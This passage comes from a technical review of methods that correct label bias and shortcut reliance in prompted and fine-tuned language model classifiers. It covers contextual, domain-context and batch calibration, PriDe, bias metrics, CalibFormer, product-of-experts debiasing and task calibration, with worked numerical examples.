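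p(y | question) / p(y | domain phrase)

where the domain phrase is usually just the end of the question's template, such as "because" or "the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) in the method's name. It measures how much more likely the answer becomes once the model has the question.

Dividing each answer's probability by its probability after the domain phrase alone helped GPT-2 and GPT-3 on most of the datasets tested, sometimes by a lot. Without demonstrations, the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on the science questions of OpenBookQA. But it fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy, another set of science questions, and from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage. A baseline that picks the answer with the highest probability after the domain phrase alone, without seeing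 the question, suggests why. It got 10.6% on OpenBookQA, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the wording of the answers was misleading and dividing out its effect helped. On HellaSwag the baseline got 43.5%, so the wording carried real evidence about the answer, which the division removed.

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) introduced domain-context calibration in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*. When they gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, random English words and asked whether the text was "neutral" or "hate", it had no preference. When they drew the random words from a dataset of tweets instead, it gave "hate" 95%. They attribute this to which words tend to occur together in ordinary text. For example, medical vocabulary occurs more often in texts about sick people than about healthy ones, so it may raise the probability of "sick" regardless of what a particular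 text means. Of the label biases, this one is closest to a shortcut because it comes from associations between words and labels.

To estimate the vocabulary bias, Fei and colleagues draw as many random words as an average text contains, record the label probabilities, repeat this 20 times and average the results. With eight demonstrations, this correction, called domain-context calibration, improved macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over labels) by an average of 20% for GPT-J on 24 datasets and 18% for GPT-3 on some of them. The gains were largest where the vocabulary biased the model most. On three tweet datasets without demonstrations, GPT-J scored 56.0 uncorrected, 30.9 with contextual calibration and 65.9 with domain-context calibration. Fei and colleagues also tried renaming the labels "X" and "Y" to avoid the bias. This removed the vocabulary bias, but the model was less accurate than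 with "neutral" and "hate" after correction.

However, the correction removes only the vocabulary's average effect on the label probabilities, because it applies the same shift to a tweet full of insults as to a tweet without any.

Batch calibration does away with artificial inputs. Zhou and colleagues run the prompt on a batch of M real, unlabelled inputs and subtract each label's average score:

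score(y | x) = log p(y | P, x) − (1/M) Σᵢ log p(y | P, xᵢ)

Batch calibration is equivalent to dividing each label's probability by the geometric mean of that label's probabilities over a batch of inputs. About ten inputs were enough for good results, and a running average can replace the fixed batch. A comparison on 13 tasks used one demonstration per label and two sizes of PaLM 2, Google's main model of 2023. The small model's average accuracy was 66.2% uncorrected, 62.4% with contextual calibration, 65.0% with domain-context calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. The large model averaged 75.2%, 77.8%, 76.9% and 81.1%, in the same order.

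### PriDe and the order of options

In multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the label is a letter, and models are often biased toward some letters. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). On questions where each letter was right equally often, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. The letters themselves seem to matter more than the positions of the options. Most of the imbalance went away when GPT-3.5 had to write out the chosen answer without letters, whereas shuffling the letters changed little.

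PriDe assumes that the probability a model gives an option letter is proportional to its prior probability for that letter times its probability for the text next to it. Rotating the texts among the letters separates the two. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives A odds of 3.5 to 1 when text X is next to A, and 0.643 to 1 when X is next to B. Multiplying these odds cancels the effect of the texts, which raises the odds of A in the first order and lowers them by the same factor in the second. The product is 2.25, and its square root, 1.5, is the prior odds of A, or 60% against 40%. Dividing 3.5 by 1.5 gives odds of 2.33 to 1 for X, so the model's probability for X is 70% after the correction.

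For questions with four options, PriDe does the same with four rotations, so that each option's text appears once next to each letter. Rotating every question would take four times as many model runs, so Zheng and colleagues rotated only a small part of the test set, such as 5%. They then divided the label probabilities for the remaining questions by the average preference found there. GPT-3.5 did not return probabilities, so they sampled 100 answers per question and used the frequencies instead. The estimated preferences carried over fairly well from one school subject to another, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. The correction mostly changed answers the model had been unsure of.

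Rotation can only detect a preference that stays with the letter. If a model favours famous names, that preference moves with the text, and PriDe treats it as belief. As expected, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that a correction that modelled popularity directly beat PriDe on all four models tested, on questions designed as traps for a popularity bias. Whoever designs such a correction has to know what the unwanted pattern is, as with a handmade bias expert in training.

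### Measuring label bias

Most of this work tests whether a correction raises accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about bias. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured label bias directly in ten models on 279 tasks. They used two measures because neither captures all of the bias on its own.

BiasScore compares the model's average label probabilities with an even split:

BiasScore = ½ Σ_y | average probability of y − 1 / number of labels |

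A model that gives "yes" an average probability of 55% and "no" 45% has a BiasScore of only 0.05. But if it gives "yes" 55% on every input, it never answers "no". The second measure, relative standard deviation (RSD), detects this. It is the standard deviation of the accuracies on the different labels, divided by overall accuracy. A model that always answers "yes" has accuracies of 100% on "yes" and 0% on "no", so its RSD is 1 when both labels are equally common.

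Llama-2 models given two or fewer demonstrations had an average RSD of 0.6 or more. In a balanced two-label task with 50% accuracy, an RSD of 0.6 would mean that the model was right on 80% of the items with one label and 20% of those with the other. Eight demonstrations lowered the average RSD to about 0.4, and adding more had little further effect. Training the models to follow instructions also lowered RSD, but often raised BiasScore. An uneven mix of labels among the demonstrations mattered less than Zhao and colleagues' results for GPT-3 would suggest. In two-label tasks with eight demonstrations, the imbalance had little effect unless one label made up more than three quarters of the demonstrations.

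In these tests, contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all, and it made label bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration helped when there were few demonstrations, but mostly failed on instruction-tuned models given eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suspect that "N/A" and strings of random words are too unlike the carefully written inputs these models saw in training. The models they tested date from 2023, but nearly every current chat model is also instruction-tuned, so the results probably still apply.

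### How a content-free input misleads

The choice of content-free input affected accuracy even in Zhao and colleagues' own tests. On film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 79.4% with "the man." as the input, and 69.1% with "the". Fei and colleagues found that GPT-J favored "positive" in sentiment tasks after calibration with "N/A", and that repeating "N/A" more times made this bias worse. Random English words did not have this effect.

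The problem is greater in tasks with two texts. In QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, the content-free item has "N/A" in both places. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model treats the two identical strings as a match and therefore answers "entailment". If so, the estimate of label bias includes the effect of the word-overlap shortcut. Contextual calibration lowered the small PaLM 2's QNLI score from 81.2% to 56.9%, and domain-context calibration lowered it to 65.6%. The explanation may be incomplete, however. Dividing by an inflated probability of entailment should make that answer less likely on real inputs, yet Zhou and colleagues report that the calibrated answers leaned toward it.

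Another error is that a label with more tokens tends to get a lower probability, because its token probabilities are multiplied together. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that contextual calibration was mainly meant for short labels, often a single token, and proposes a version that calibrates the label as a whole.

An estimate also applies to only one prompt. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) lists rating labels in both natural and reversed order, so it needs a separate "N/A" query for each order. Some systems choose new demonstrations for every input, so a single estimate doesn't work for all their prompts. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that making a new estimate for every input takes several extra queries each time, which soon adds up to a lot of computation.

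### How a batch average misleads

Batch calibration avoids the trouble with "N/A", but it assumes that an unbiased model would favour no label on average. This is false when the true labels are unbalanced.

Take 100 reviews, of which 80 are positive, and a model without label bias that gets all of them right. It gives 60 clearly positive reviews a logit of 2 (a probability of 88%), 20 lukewarm positive reviews a logit of 0.5 (62%) and 20 negative reviews a logit of −2 (12%). The average logit is

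(60 × 2 + 20 × 0.5 − 20 × 2) / 100 = 0.9

The average score is above zero because most of the reviews are positive, but batch calibration treats the 0.9 as bias and subtracts it from every review's score. The lukewarm reviews drop to −0.4, a 40% probability of being positive, so the model now labels them negative. Accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. Even if every review in a batch were positive, batch calibration would label some of them negative unless they all had the same score.

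The error is easy to avoid when the true labels are known. Reif and Schwartz average the probabilities within each true label, then average the results. In the example, the mean probability of "positive" is 82% among the positive reviews and 12% among the negative ones. The average of the two is 47%, so the model needs almost no correction. Reif and Schwartz take the labels from the demonstrations already in the prompt, so their method needs no further data.

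Zhou and colleagues' own remedy, which also needs labels, is to multiply the correction by a strength chosen using labelled examples. For the small PaLM 2, this raised accuracy from 75.0% to 83.9% on CB, a small NLI test, and from 68.6% to 74.3% on MRPC, a test of paraphrases. It made little difference on most of the other tasks, and the average gain over all 13 was one point. The full correction was therefore often about right, but without labels there is no way to tell which tasks need a different strength.

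### Where the methods stand in 2026

No single correction has proved best. *RBCorr* (2026) compares a new method of that name with contextual and batch calibration on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. RBCorr generally improved accuracy the most on questions with two or three options, while batch calibration generally did so on questions with four. Both generally did better than contextual calibration, and RBCorr removed the most bias in nearly all cases.

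There is also evidence that any fixed shift has limits. In a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) studied how four models' results on individual examples change with the wording of the prompt. On average, 54% of the variability came from the interaction between the wording and the example, and on some tasks more than 70%. A correction that is the same for every input cannot directly correct for such differences, but it may remove some of them, because a uniform shift changes the answers only for inputs near the cutoff. The thesis is about training methods and does not test calibration, so it doesn't show how much a fixed shift would remove.

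*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, October 2026) addresses the other sense of calibration. It presents CalibFormer, a network with 0.61 million parameters that corrects confidence for models and tasks it was not trained on. CalibFormer uses the demonstrations as a small test set. For each demonstration, it takes in the probabilities of the model's top two labels and how well the model did on the previous one. From this record, it predicts the probability that the model's answer to the new input is right. It then multiplies all the logits by a single factor, chosen so that the top label gets exactly this probability.

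Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on three models and ten tasks and tested it on four other models and eight other tasks. For Phi-4-mini with randomly chosen demonstrations, average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 25.7% to 7.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested on four of the tasks, it fell from 12.2% to 4.5%. In a few cases where a model was already well calibrated, CalibFormer made its calibration slightly worse.

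CalibFormer improves the model's confidence estimates but doesn't correct label bias. Like temperature scaling, it never changes which label is most probable, so a model that wrongly favors "yes" will still answer "yes", only with less confidence. Correcting label bias can likewise fail to improve confidence estimates. Dhar and colleagues also tried a correction that estimates the prompt's label bias from its demonstrations, and average ECE on Phi-4-mini rose from 25.7% to 27.8%.

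### Good confidence can go with heavy use of shortcuts

Bihani and Rayz (2024) argue in *The Reliability Paradox* that low calibration error, sometimes taken as a sign that a model is reliable, can be a sign that it is unreliable. They fine-tuned five models of BERT's generation on eight classification datasets and counted the predictions that relied on shortcuts. A prediction counted if the words that influenced it most were also among the words most strongly tied to the predicted label in the data. They conclude that models with lower expected calibration error (ECE) tend to rely more on shortcuts.

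Some of their results fit this well. On CoLA, a test of grammaticality, 67% of BERT's predictions counted as shortcuts and its ECE was 0.11, whereas DeBERTa had 54% and 0.22. But when the five models are compared within each dataset using the published figures, more shortcuts go with lower ECE in three datasets and with higher ECE in four, while in the eighth, AG News, all five models had the same ECE. On TREC, for example, BERT had both the most shortcuts and by far the highest ECE. The shortcut count is also too broad, since it can include words like "awesome" in a positive review, which are legitimate evidence.

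Good confidence calibration does not rule out shortcuts, regardless of these figures. As in the earlier example with λ(s), a probability that depends on a shortcut is correct as long as the association holds. A model can therefore always use a shortcut and still have an ECE of zero on familiar data. This does not imply that improving a model's confidence calibration makes it use more shortcuts. Bihani and Rayz did not test the label-bias corrections, which have a different purpose, so their results are not evidence about those corrections.

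CalibFormer probably has the same limitation. If the demonstrations come from familiar data, a model that relies on a shortcut gets most of them right, so they provide no basis for lowering confidence on an input where the shortcut fails.

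## In what sense is calibration a product of experts?

Calibration and product-of-experts training share a formula, which divides a model's label probabilities by an estimate of the bias. Training produces a model whose outputs approximate this quotient, while calibration computes it from the outputs of a finished model. The usual calibration methods divide by the same numbers for every input, so they can't remove a shortcut, which appears in only some inputs. Calibration with a separate estimate for each input could remove it in principle.

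### One equation, solved for another term

Clark and colleagues justified the product by splitting p(y | x) into a factor for the signal and a factor for the shortcut. Solving their equation for the signal gives

p(y | signal) ∝ p(y | x) × p(y) / p(y | shortcut)

The left side is the answer that the input supports once the shortcut is removed. In product-of-experts training, the main model learns to approximate the left side without computing the right side. At test time, one could instead compute the right side by doing the division with an ordinary model's probabilities.

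Xiong, Chen and colleagues write out this quotient in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*. They assume equally common labels, so that p(y) drops out. The main model that minimizes the product's loss is then

m(y) = [p(y | x) / b(y)] / Σₖ [p(k | x) / b(k)]

where b is the bias expert. This has the same form as contextual calibration, with b(y) in place of the probabilities for "N/A". It is a firmer basis for the comparison than the one Song and colleagues gave, which was only that both methods adjust probabilities. The formula does not hold for the learned-mixin, because its adjustable exponent changes which main model is best.

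The decomposition normally requires the shortcut and the signal to be independent given the label. Xiong and colleagues also derive it from a different assumption, under which the shortcut predicts the label only because of how people selected the data. They suppose that the shortcut is unrelated to the label in an unbiased population of texts, but that the dataset's builders chose a target label based on the shortcut alone and kept only the texts whose true label matched. Dividing by the bias expert then recovers the label probabilities of the unbiased population.

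### Two inputs with the same score

One example is NLI with two equally common labels, entailment and non-entailment, where the shortcut is word overlap. A model gives entailment a probability of 70% for two sentence pairs. In the first pair, the hypothesis repeats nearly all the words of the premise, and the bias expert gives entailment 90%. The second pair has moderate overlap, and the bias expert gives entailment 50%.

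For the high-overlap pair, the model's odds are 0.70 / 0.30 ≈ 2.33 and the bias expert's are 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. Dividing gives odds of about 0.26, or a probability of about 21%. The model gave entailment a lower probability than the overlap alone justifies, so something else in the text must count against entailment. For the moderate-overlap pair, the bias expert's odds are 1, so the model's 70% doesn't change.

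Constant calibration applies the same correction to both pairs. If the model gives entailment a 60% probability on the content-free input, the correction divides both pairs' odds of entailment by 1.5, and both end up at 61%.

| Probability of entailment | High overlap | Moderate overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Bias expert | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After division by the bias expert | 0.21 | 0.70 |
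| After constant calibration with 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Multiplying by the bias expert recovers the original probability. If the main model in product-of-experts training gives the high-overlap pair 21% and the bias expert gives it 90%, their normalized product is again 70%, which fits the training data.

With two equally common labels, division gives entailment exactly when the model's probability of entailment is higher than the bias expert's. The bias expert's probability is therefore the cutoff for each input, here 90% for one pair and 50% for the other. Constant calibration uses a cutoff of 60% for every input.

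### Why a constant correction cannot reorder inputs

The proof for two labels is short. Let p(x) be the model's probability of entailment for an input x, and let b be the constant estimate. The corrected logit is

log [p(x) / (1 − p(x))] − log [b / (1 − b)]

The subtracted term is the same number for every x. The logit rises whenever p(x) rises, so if p(x) is greater than p(x′), the corrected logit of x is also greater than that of x′. Converting logits back to probabilities preserves this order. The corrected probability passes 50% exactly where p(x) passes b, so the correction changes the answers only by moving the cutoff. AUROC depends only on the order, so it stays the same, as the experiments of Matton and colleagues confirm.

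This matters when a shortcut makes the model rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 85% for a high-overlap pair without entailment and 60% for a moderate-overlap pair with entailment. No constant cutoff classifies both correctly, because it would have to be above 85% and below 60%. Dividing by the bias expert's probabilities, 90% and 50%, and renormalizing gives 39% and 60%, so a 50% cutoff classifies both pairs correctly.

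With three or more labels, the result is slightly weaker. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that adding a fixed amount to each label's logit multiplies the odds between any two labels by a fixed factor. The adjustment therefore never changes how inputs rank by those odds, but it can change how they rank by the probability of a single label.

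Suppose a constant correction divides the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction by 25%, 25% and 50%, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. An input with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% goes from 50% to 53% for entailment, while one with 45%, 5% and 50% goes from 45% to 60%, which puts it above the first. This change in order depends only on how the model divided the remaining probability between neutral and contradiction. The correction has no information about the shortcut, so two inputs with identical label probabilities get identical corrected probabilities, even if only one contains the shortcut.

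### Constant bias experts in training

A constant bias expert can also go into training, and here the two routes are easiest to compare. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, deal with datasets in which some labels are far more common than others. Let π(y) be the share of label y in the training data. They describe two ways to stop a classifier from favouring common labels:

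- After ordinary training, subtract log π(y) from each logit.
- During training, add log π(y) to each logit inside the loss, and leave it out at test time.

Adding log π(y) inside the loss is product-of-experts training with a bias expert that predicts the label frequencies for every input. Menon and colleagues point out that the trained model's logits plus log π(y) form a classifier fitted to the data in the ordinary way. Leaving out log π(y) at test time is therefore the same as subtracting it from that classifier. When the loss has no separate local minima, as in logistic regression, they expect no difference between adding the term during training and subtracting it from an ordinary classifier afterward. Neural networks have many minima, and the added term is likely to lead training to a different one.

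*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) proves that, for linear classifiers on linearly separable data, gradient descent with a constant offset in the loss amounts to ordinary training with shifted intercepts, and the weights converge to the same direction. In this setting, a constant bias expert does not change how much the classifier relies on each feature relative to the others.

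The argument extends to a real shortcut when the model is a plain logistic regression with the shortcut among its features, and the bias expert's logit is a multiple of that feature. Product-of-experts training then gives the same weights as ordinary training, except that the shortcut's weight is lower by that multiple. Subtracting the bias expert's logit after ordinary training gives the same predictions. Any advantage of product-of-experts training over dividing out the bias afterward must therefore come from something logistic regression lacks, such as learned features.

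### Estimates that vary with the shortcut

A correction with one constant for each value of the shortcut falls between a single constant and a full bias expert. Matton and colleagues built versions of contextual and batch calibration that use this correction, and they call them shortcut-conditioned. By their formula, subtracting λ(s) would be exactly right. But a batch average doesn't quite isolate λ(s), because it also includes the average logit from the content of the inputs that share a shortcut value.

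The counterpart in training is BiasBal, which *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) describes and extends. BiasBal estimates from the training data how common each label is for each value of a known bias, and builds these frequencies into the loss. If the bias isn't labelled, the extended version trains a deliberately biased classifier and uses its predictions in place of the frequencies, which makes the method very close to a product of experts.

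| What the bias estimate depends on | Used in training | Used at test time |
|---|---|---|
| The label alone | Logit-adjusted loss | Logit adjustment after training; contextual and batch calibration |
| The label and the shortcut's value | BiasBal | Shortcut-conditioned calibration |
| The label and a bias expert's view of the input | Product of experts | Division by the bias expert |

Within each row, the methods are meant to compute the same quotient. Ordinary calibration and ordinary product-of-experts training are two rows and one column apart, which may be why people can sense that they are related but find it hard to say how.

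### What division cannot add

Division can only use information already in the finished model's output. In the extreme case, an ordinary model has learned only the shortcut, so p(y | x) equals p(y | shortcut) and the quotient gives every label the same probability on every input. Product-of-experts training on the same data would have kept pushing the main model to learn something else, because the examples that break the shortcut produce the largest gradients for that model.

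Partial learning is probably more common. Suppose the content of a text should change the odds by a factor of 4, but the model has learned to change them by a factor of only 1.5 because the shortcut already explained most of its training examples. Dividing by a perfect estimate of the bias removes the shortcut and leaves the factor of 1.5. The answer may now be right, but it rests on weak evidence, and a small error in the bias estimate can reverse it.

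Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, make a similar argument about models that read text and images together. They describe a correction that takes the model's probabilities and subtracts those it produces when given only the distracting parts of the text or the image. They argue that this correction stays outside the model and does not fundamentally change its representations or its reliance on the shortcut. They give this as a reason to move the debiasing into training, but do not present it as a measured result. The correction also needs three model runs per input and labelled examples to choose its strength, whereas the version used only in training needs one run per input afterward.

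In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that the more strongly training pushed a model away from a known bias, the more of that bias its internal representations encoded. Debiasing therefore seems, at least in part, to change how a model uses the bias it encodes rather than remove it.

Even so, division isn't equivalent to training. A model may represent useful content that has little influence on its answers. Training can increase that influence, even if it changes only the final layer, but dividing the label probabilities can't, because the content can't be recovered from them.

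### A prompted model was not fitted to the task's data

The quotient is exact only if p(y | x) is the true probability of the label in the same data that the bias expert describes. Fine-tuning pushes a model toward these probabilities. Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition*, discuss this requirement for the simpler task of dividing out label frequencies. They consider a perfect match unattainable in practice, but show that the model's confidence must at least be well calibrated. Their image classifiers were not well calibrated by default, so they blended pairs of examples and their labels during training, which is not possible with a finished model.

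A prompted language model is further from the requirement because it learned to predict text in general and may never have trained on the dataset. It may therefore rely on a shortcut more or less than the dataset justifies. Suppose word overlap predicts entailment 90% of the time in MultiNLI, but the prompted model gives it only modest weight. For a high-overlap pair whose content favours neither label, the model gives entailment a probability of 60%, while the correct probability without the shortcut is 50%. Dividing the model's odds by those of a bias expert trained on MultiNLI gives 1.5 / 9 ≈ 0.17, or a probability of about 14%, so the correction turns high overlap into strong evidence against entailment.

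Overconfidence causes a different error. If the model's logits are all twice as large as they should be, its logit for an input is 2 × (content + λ(s)). Subtracting the correct λ(s) leaves 2 × content + λ(s), so the shortcut still has half its original influence relative to the content. For this reason, Menon and colleagues mention temperature scaling as a possible first step. Calibration in the sense of correcting bias may therefore depend on calibration in the sense of accurate confidence.

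According to *Prior2Posterior* (2024), even a trained classifier's preference for common labels can differ from the label frequencies in its training set, so it is better to estimate the preference from the model's own predictions. Similarly, the divisor used to correct a prompted model should measure how strongly that model relies on the shortcut, but a bias expert trained on a dataset measures how well the shortcut works on that dataset.

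### Removing the label preference twice

A bias expert trained on data with uneven label frequencies learns those frequencies along with the shortcut. Dividing by the expert's probabilities removes both, and multiplying by the factor p(y) in the decomposition restores the frequencies. If the expert has learned only the frequencies, the two steps cancel and the formula leaves the model unchanged. Ordinary calibration therefore matches the quotient only when p(y) is left out, which amounts to targeting equal label frequencies.

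Combining corrections can remove the same label bias twice. Suppose 80% of the answers in a dataset are "yes", and an input contains no evidence either way. The model and the bias expert both give "yes" a probability of 80%. Dividing the model's probabilities by the expert's and renormalizing gives 50%. If the user also applies contextual calibration, with an estimate of 80% from the original model, the probability drops to 20%, and the model answers "no" without evidence. Estimating the label bias again from the corrected outputs would avoid this, because none would remain.

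*A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024) warns of the same redundancy when a developer adjusts the logits for label frequency both in the loss and after training. The correction in *Extracting or Guessing?* (2022), a study of models that work out the order of events in a text, uses the model's prediction from the event words alone, which varies by input, and its prediction from an empty text. The first prediction presumably contains much of the preference that the second reveals, so dividing by both at full strength would risk removing that preference twice.

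*Generalized Logit Adjustment* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of a fine-tuned model and a model used without fine-tuning. The product contains both models' label preferences, so the formula subtracts each preference once from the summed logits. It then adds the logarithm of the label frequencies expected at test time, which has no effect when the labels are equally common.

One can also replace an old association instead of removing it. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) treats each combination of a label and a nuisance factor, such as a shortcut, as a separate label. It estimates how common each combination is in unlabelled test data and adjusts the predictions to match. A shortcut that is still slightly predictive can therefore still contribute, whereas the plain quotient discards it. On several image and text datasets and on chest X-rays, the method did better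 than ordinary training and than methods that try to ignore the nuisance factor.

### What an inaccurate bias expert does to the quotient

Xiong and colleagues prove two theorems for the two-label case about bias experts whose confidence is wrong. The cutoff rule from the earlier example makes the theorems easier to follow.

Theorem 1 concerns the gap between the probability the bias expert gives a label and that label's actual share among all inputs where it gives that probability. Once this gap exceeds a certain threshold, a larger gap means that the ideal main model agrees less often with the answer the signal alone supports. This happens because the bias expert's probability serves as the cutoff. If entailment's actual share is 80% but the bias expert gives it 90%, every input whose probability of entailment given the full input lies between 80% and 90% gets the wrong label.

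A given gap does less harm when the signal is more decisive. Suppose the true probability of entailment given the shortcut is 80%, and the signal always favours one of the two labels with at least 90% probability. The full probability of entailment is then either above 97% or below 31%. Any cutoff between these values works, so even a badly calibrated bias expert does no harm. If the signal may be as weak as 60%, the full probability can be as low as 86% when the signal favours entailment and as high as 73% when it favours the other label, which leaves much less room for error. Xiong and colleagues expect the theorem to matter most for language tasks such as NLI, where people often disagree about the right label.

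Theorem 2 concerns familiar data, where the shortcut still helps. On such data, the quotient's answer differs from the best answer exactly when the bias expert gives the best answer a higher probability than the full model does. In the high-overlap pair, the bias expert's 90% exceeded the model's 70%, so the answer changed. An overconfident bias expert causes more of these changes than necessary. Making it less confident can improve accuracy both on familiar data and when the shortcut fails. Improving the calibration of an underconfident bias expert may reduce accuracy on familiar data.

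Both theorems are about the quotient, and their proofs hold whether training or arithmetic produced it. They therefore apply to division at test time, as long as the model's own probabilities are accurate. When the bias expert is very confident, small errors in its probabilities can change the answer. If the model gives entailment 97%, dividing by a bias expert's 99% and renormalizing leaves 25%, while dividing by 95% leaves 63%.

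To test their theory, Xiong and colleagues recalibrated bias experts before using them to train BERT. They tried temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible method that also adjusts the labels relative to each other. One bias expert used word overlap in MultiNLI. Another took only the claim as input from FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence. FEVER-Symmetric is a test set in which the answer cannot be predicted from the claim alone.

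| Training of BERT (accuracy, %) | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 61.2 | 87.1 | 56.5 |
| Product of experts | 82.8 | 68.1 | 84.0 | 62.0 |
| With temperature scaling of the bias expert | 83.9 | 69.1 | 82.0 | 63.3 |
| With Dirichlet calibration of the bias expert | 84.1 | 70.7 | 87.1 | 65.9 |

Dirichlet calibration raised accuracy from 68.1% to 70.7% on HANS and from 62.0% to 65.9% on FEVER-Symmetric, and it recovered nearly all the accuracy lost on familiar data. The familiar FEVER scores are harder to interpret because label frequencies differ between training and testing. The HANS result is less certain than the FEVER-Symmetric one because accuracy varied more across five runs, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points before calibration and 1.5 after, compared with 1.3 and 1.1 on FEVER-Symmetric.

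Better confidence estimates may not explain the whole gain. Dirichlet calibration can also change which label the bias expert ranks first, and it raised the word-overlap expert's own accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%. Temperature scaling is a cleaner test of the effect of confidence because it doesn't change the top-ranked label, and it gained only 1.0 point on HANS and 1.3 on FEVER-Symmetric.

Other results fit the theory to varying degrees. A bias expert that saw only the hypothesis was underconfident, and after Dirichlet calibration the main model's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 83.2% to 82.7%, as Theorem 2 would suggest. The learned-mixin, which the theorems don't cover, dropped from 65.5% to 62.7% on HANS. Gains on images were inconsistent, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to image labels being less open to dispute.

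In all these experiments, the main model still trained alongside the bias expert, and Xiong and colleagues never divided the outputs of a finished model. The theorems also hold at test time, but the measured gains are evidence only about training.

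## Can the model's answer to part of the input serve as the bias expert?

Dividing by a separate bias estimate for each input requires a bias expert, and training one requires labelled data. A prompted model might supply the estimate itself if the user repeats the question with part of the input left out. An NLI label should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a strong preference based on the hypothesis alone could be a sign of a shortcut. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Task Calibration* to build a correction that needs no training or labels. It raised accuracy on every dataset they tried. But few of those datasets test for shortcuts, and a model's answer to part of the input is a rather unreliable bias expert.

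### Three runs for each input

Li and colleagues run the model on the premise and hypothesis together, then on the premise alone, then on the hypothesis alone. They choose the label y with the highest score:

score(y) = p(y | both) × log [ p(y | both)² / ( p(y | premise) × p(y | hypothesis) ) ]

Suppose there are two labels, and the model gives entailment a probability of 70% when it sees both texts, 60% when it sees only the premise and 90% when it sees only the hypothesis. For entailment, the fraction is 0.49 / 0.54 ≈ 0.91, and the score is 0.70 × log 0.91 ≈ −0.07. For non-entailment, the fraction is 0.09 / 0.04 = 2.25, and the score is 0.30 × log 2.25 ≈ 0.24. The answer changes to non-entailment because 70% is slightly less than 73%, the geometric mean of 60% and 90%.

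The same method works for other tasks with two-part inputs. In stance detection, where the model decides whether a text is for or against a topic, the parts are the text and the topic. In paraphrase detection, they are the two sentences.

### How mutual information leads to the score

The mutual information between a text and a label is the average of log [p(y | text) / p(y)] over the data. It measures how much the text reveals about the label. Li and colleagues start with the mutual information for both texts together and subtract half of the mutual information for each text alone:

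I(both; y) − ½ I(premise; y) − ½ I(hypothesis; y)

The label frequency p(y) cancels, which leaves the average of

log [ p(y | both) / √( p(y | premise) × p(y | hypothesis) ) ]

This average weights every combination of texts and label by its probability, which is p(both) × p(y | both). For a single input, p(both) is the same for all labels, so each label contributes p(y | both) times the logarithm. Squaring the fraction removes the root and doubles every score without changing their order, which gives the formula above. Li and colleagues chose the weights of one half because the model seemed biased on both kinds of partial input; the weights do not follow from the theory.

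The fraction inside the logarithm is the quotient form of product of experts, with equal label frequencies and the square root as the bias expert. If the score were only the logarithm, task calibration would be division by this bias expert. Because the score also has the factor p(y | both), task calibration is related to product of experts but not an instance of it.

With two labels, multiplying by p(y | both) often doesn't change which label is chosen. If the two partial answers are identical, the square roots are probabilities that sum to one. The full answer must then be above the bias expert for one label and below it for the other, so one score is positive and the other negative, and multiplying by p(y | both) can't change their order. It can change the choice when the partial answers disagree, because the roots then sum to less than one and both scores can be positive. For example,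 if the model gives entailment 80% from both texts, 95% from the premise and 50% from the hypothesis, division lowers entailment to 48% and so chooses the other label, but task calibration still chooses entailment, by 0.24 to 0.09.

With more labels, the factor also stops a label with a probability of only 2% from being chosen just because the partial inputs gave it 0.2%. However, p(y | both) still contains the shortcut, so the factor partly restores what the division removes.

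### Do prompted models answer from half the input?

Li and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct only the premise or only the hypothesis of examples from three NLI datasets. They argue that the model should always answer "not entailment" when one text is missing, but it often answered "entailment". On SciTail, a dataset made from science questions, over 90% of the model's wrong answers when it saw both texts matched the answers it gave from the hypothesis alone.

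The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because SciTail has only two labels. A model with a general preference for "entailment" would make mostly false entailment errors and would also answer "entailment" to most hypotheses shown alone. These answers would usually match even if the model ignored the hypothesis. It would help to know how often the model's correct answers match its hypothesis-only answers, but Li and colleagues report the match rate only for errors.

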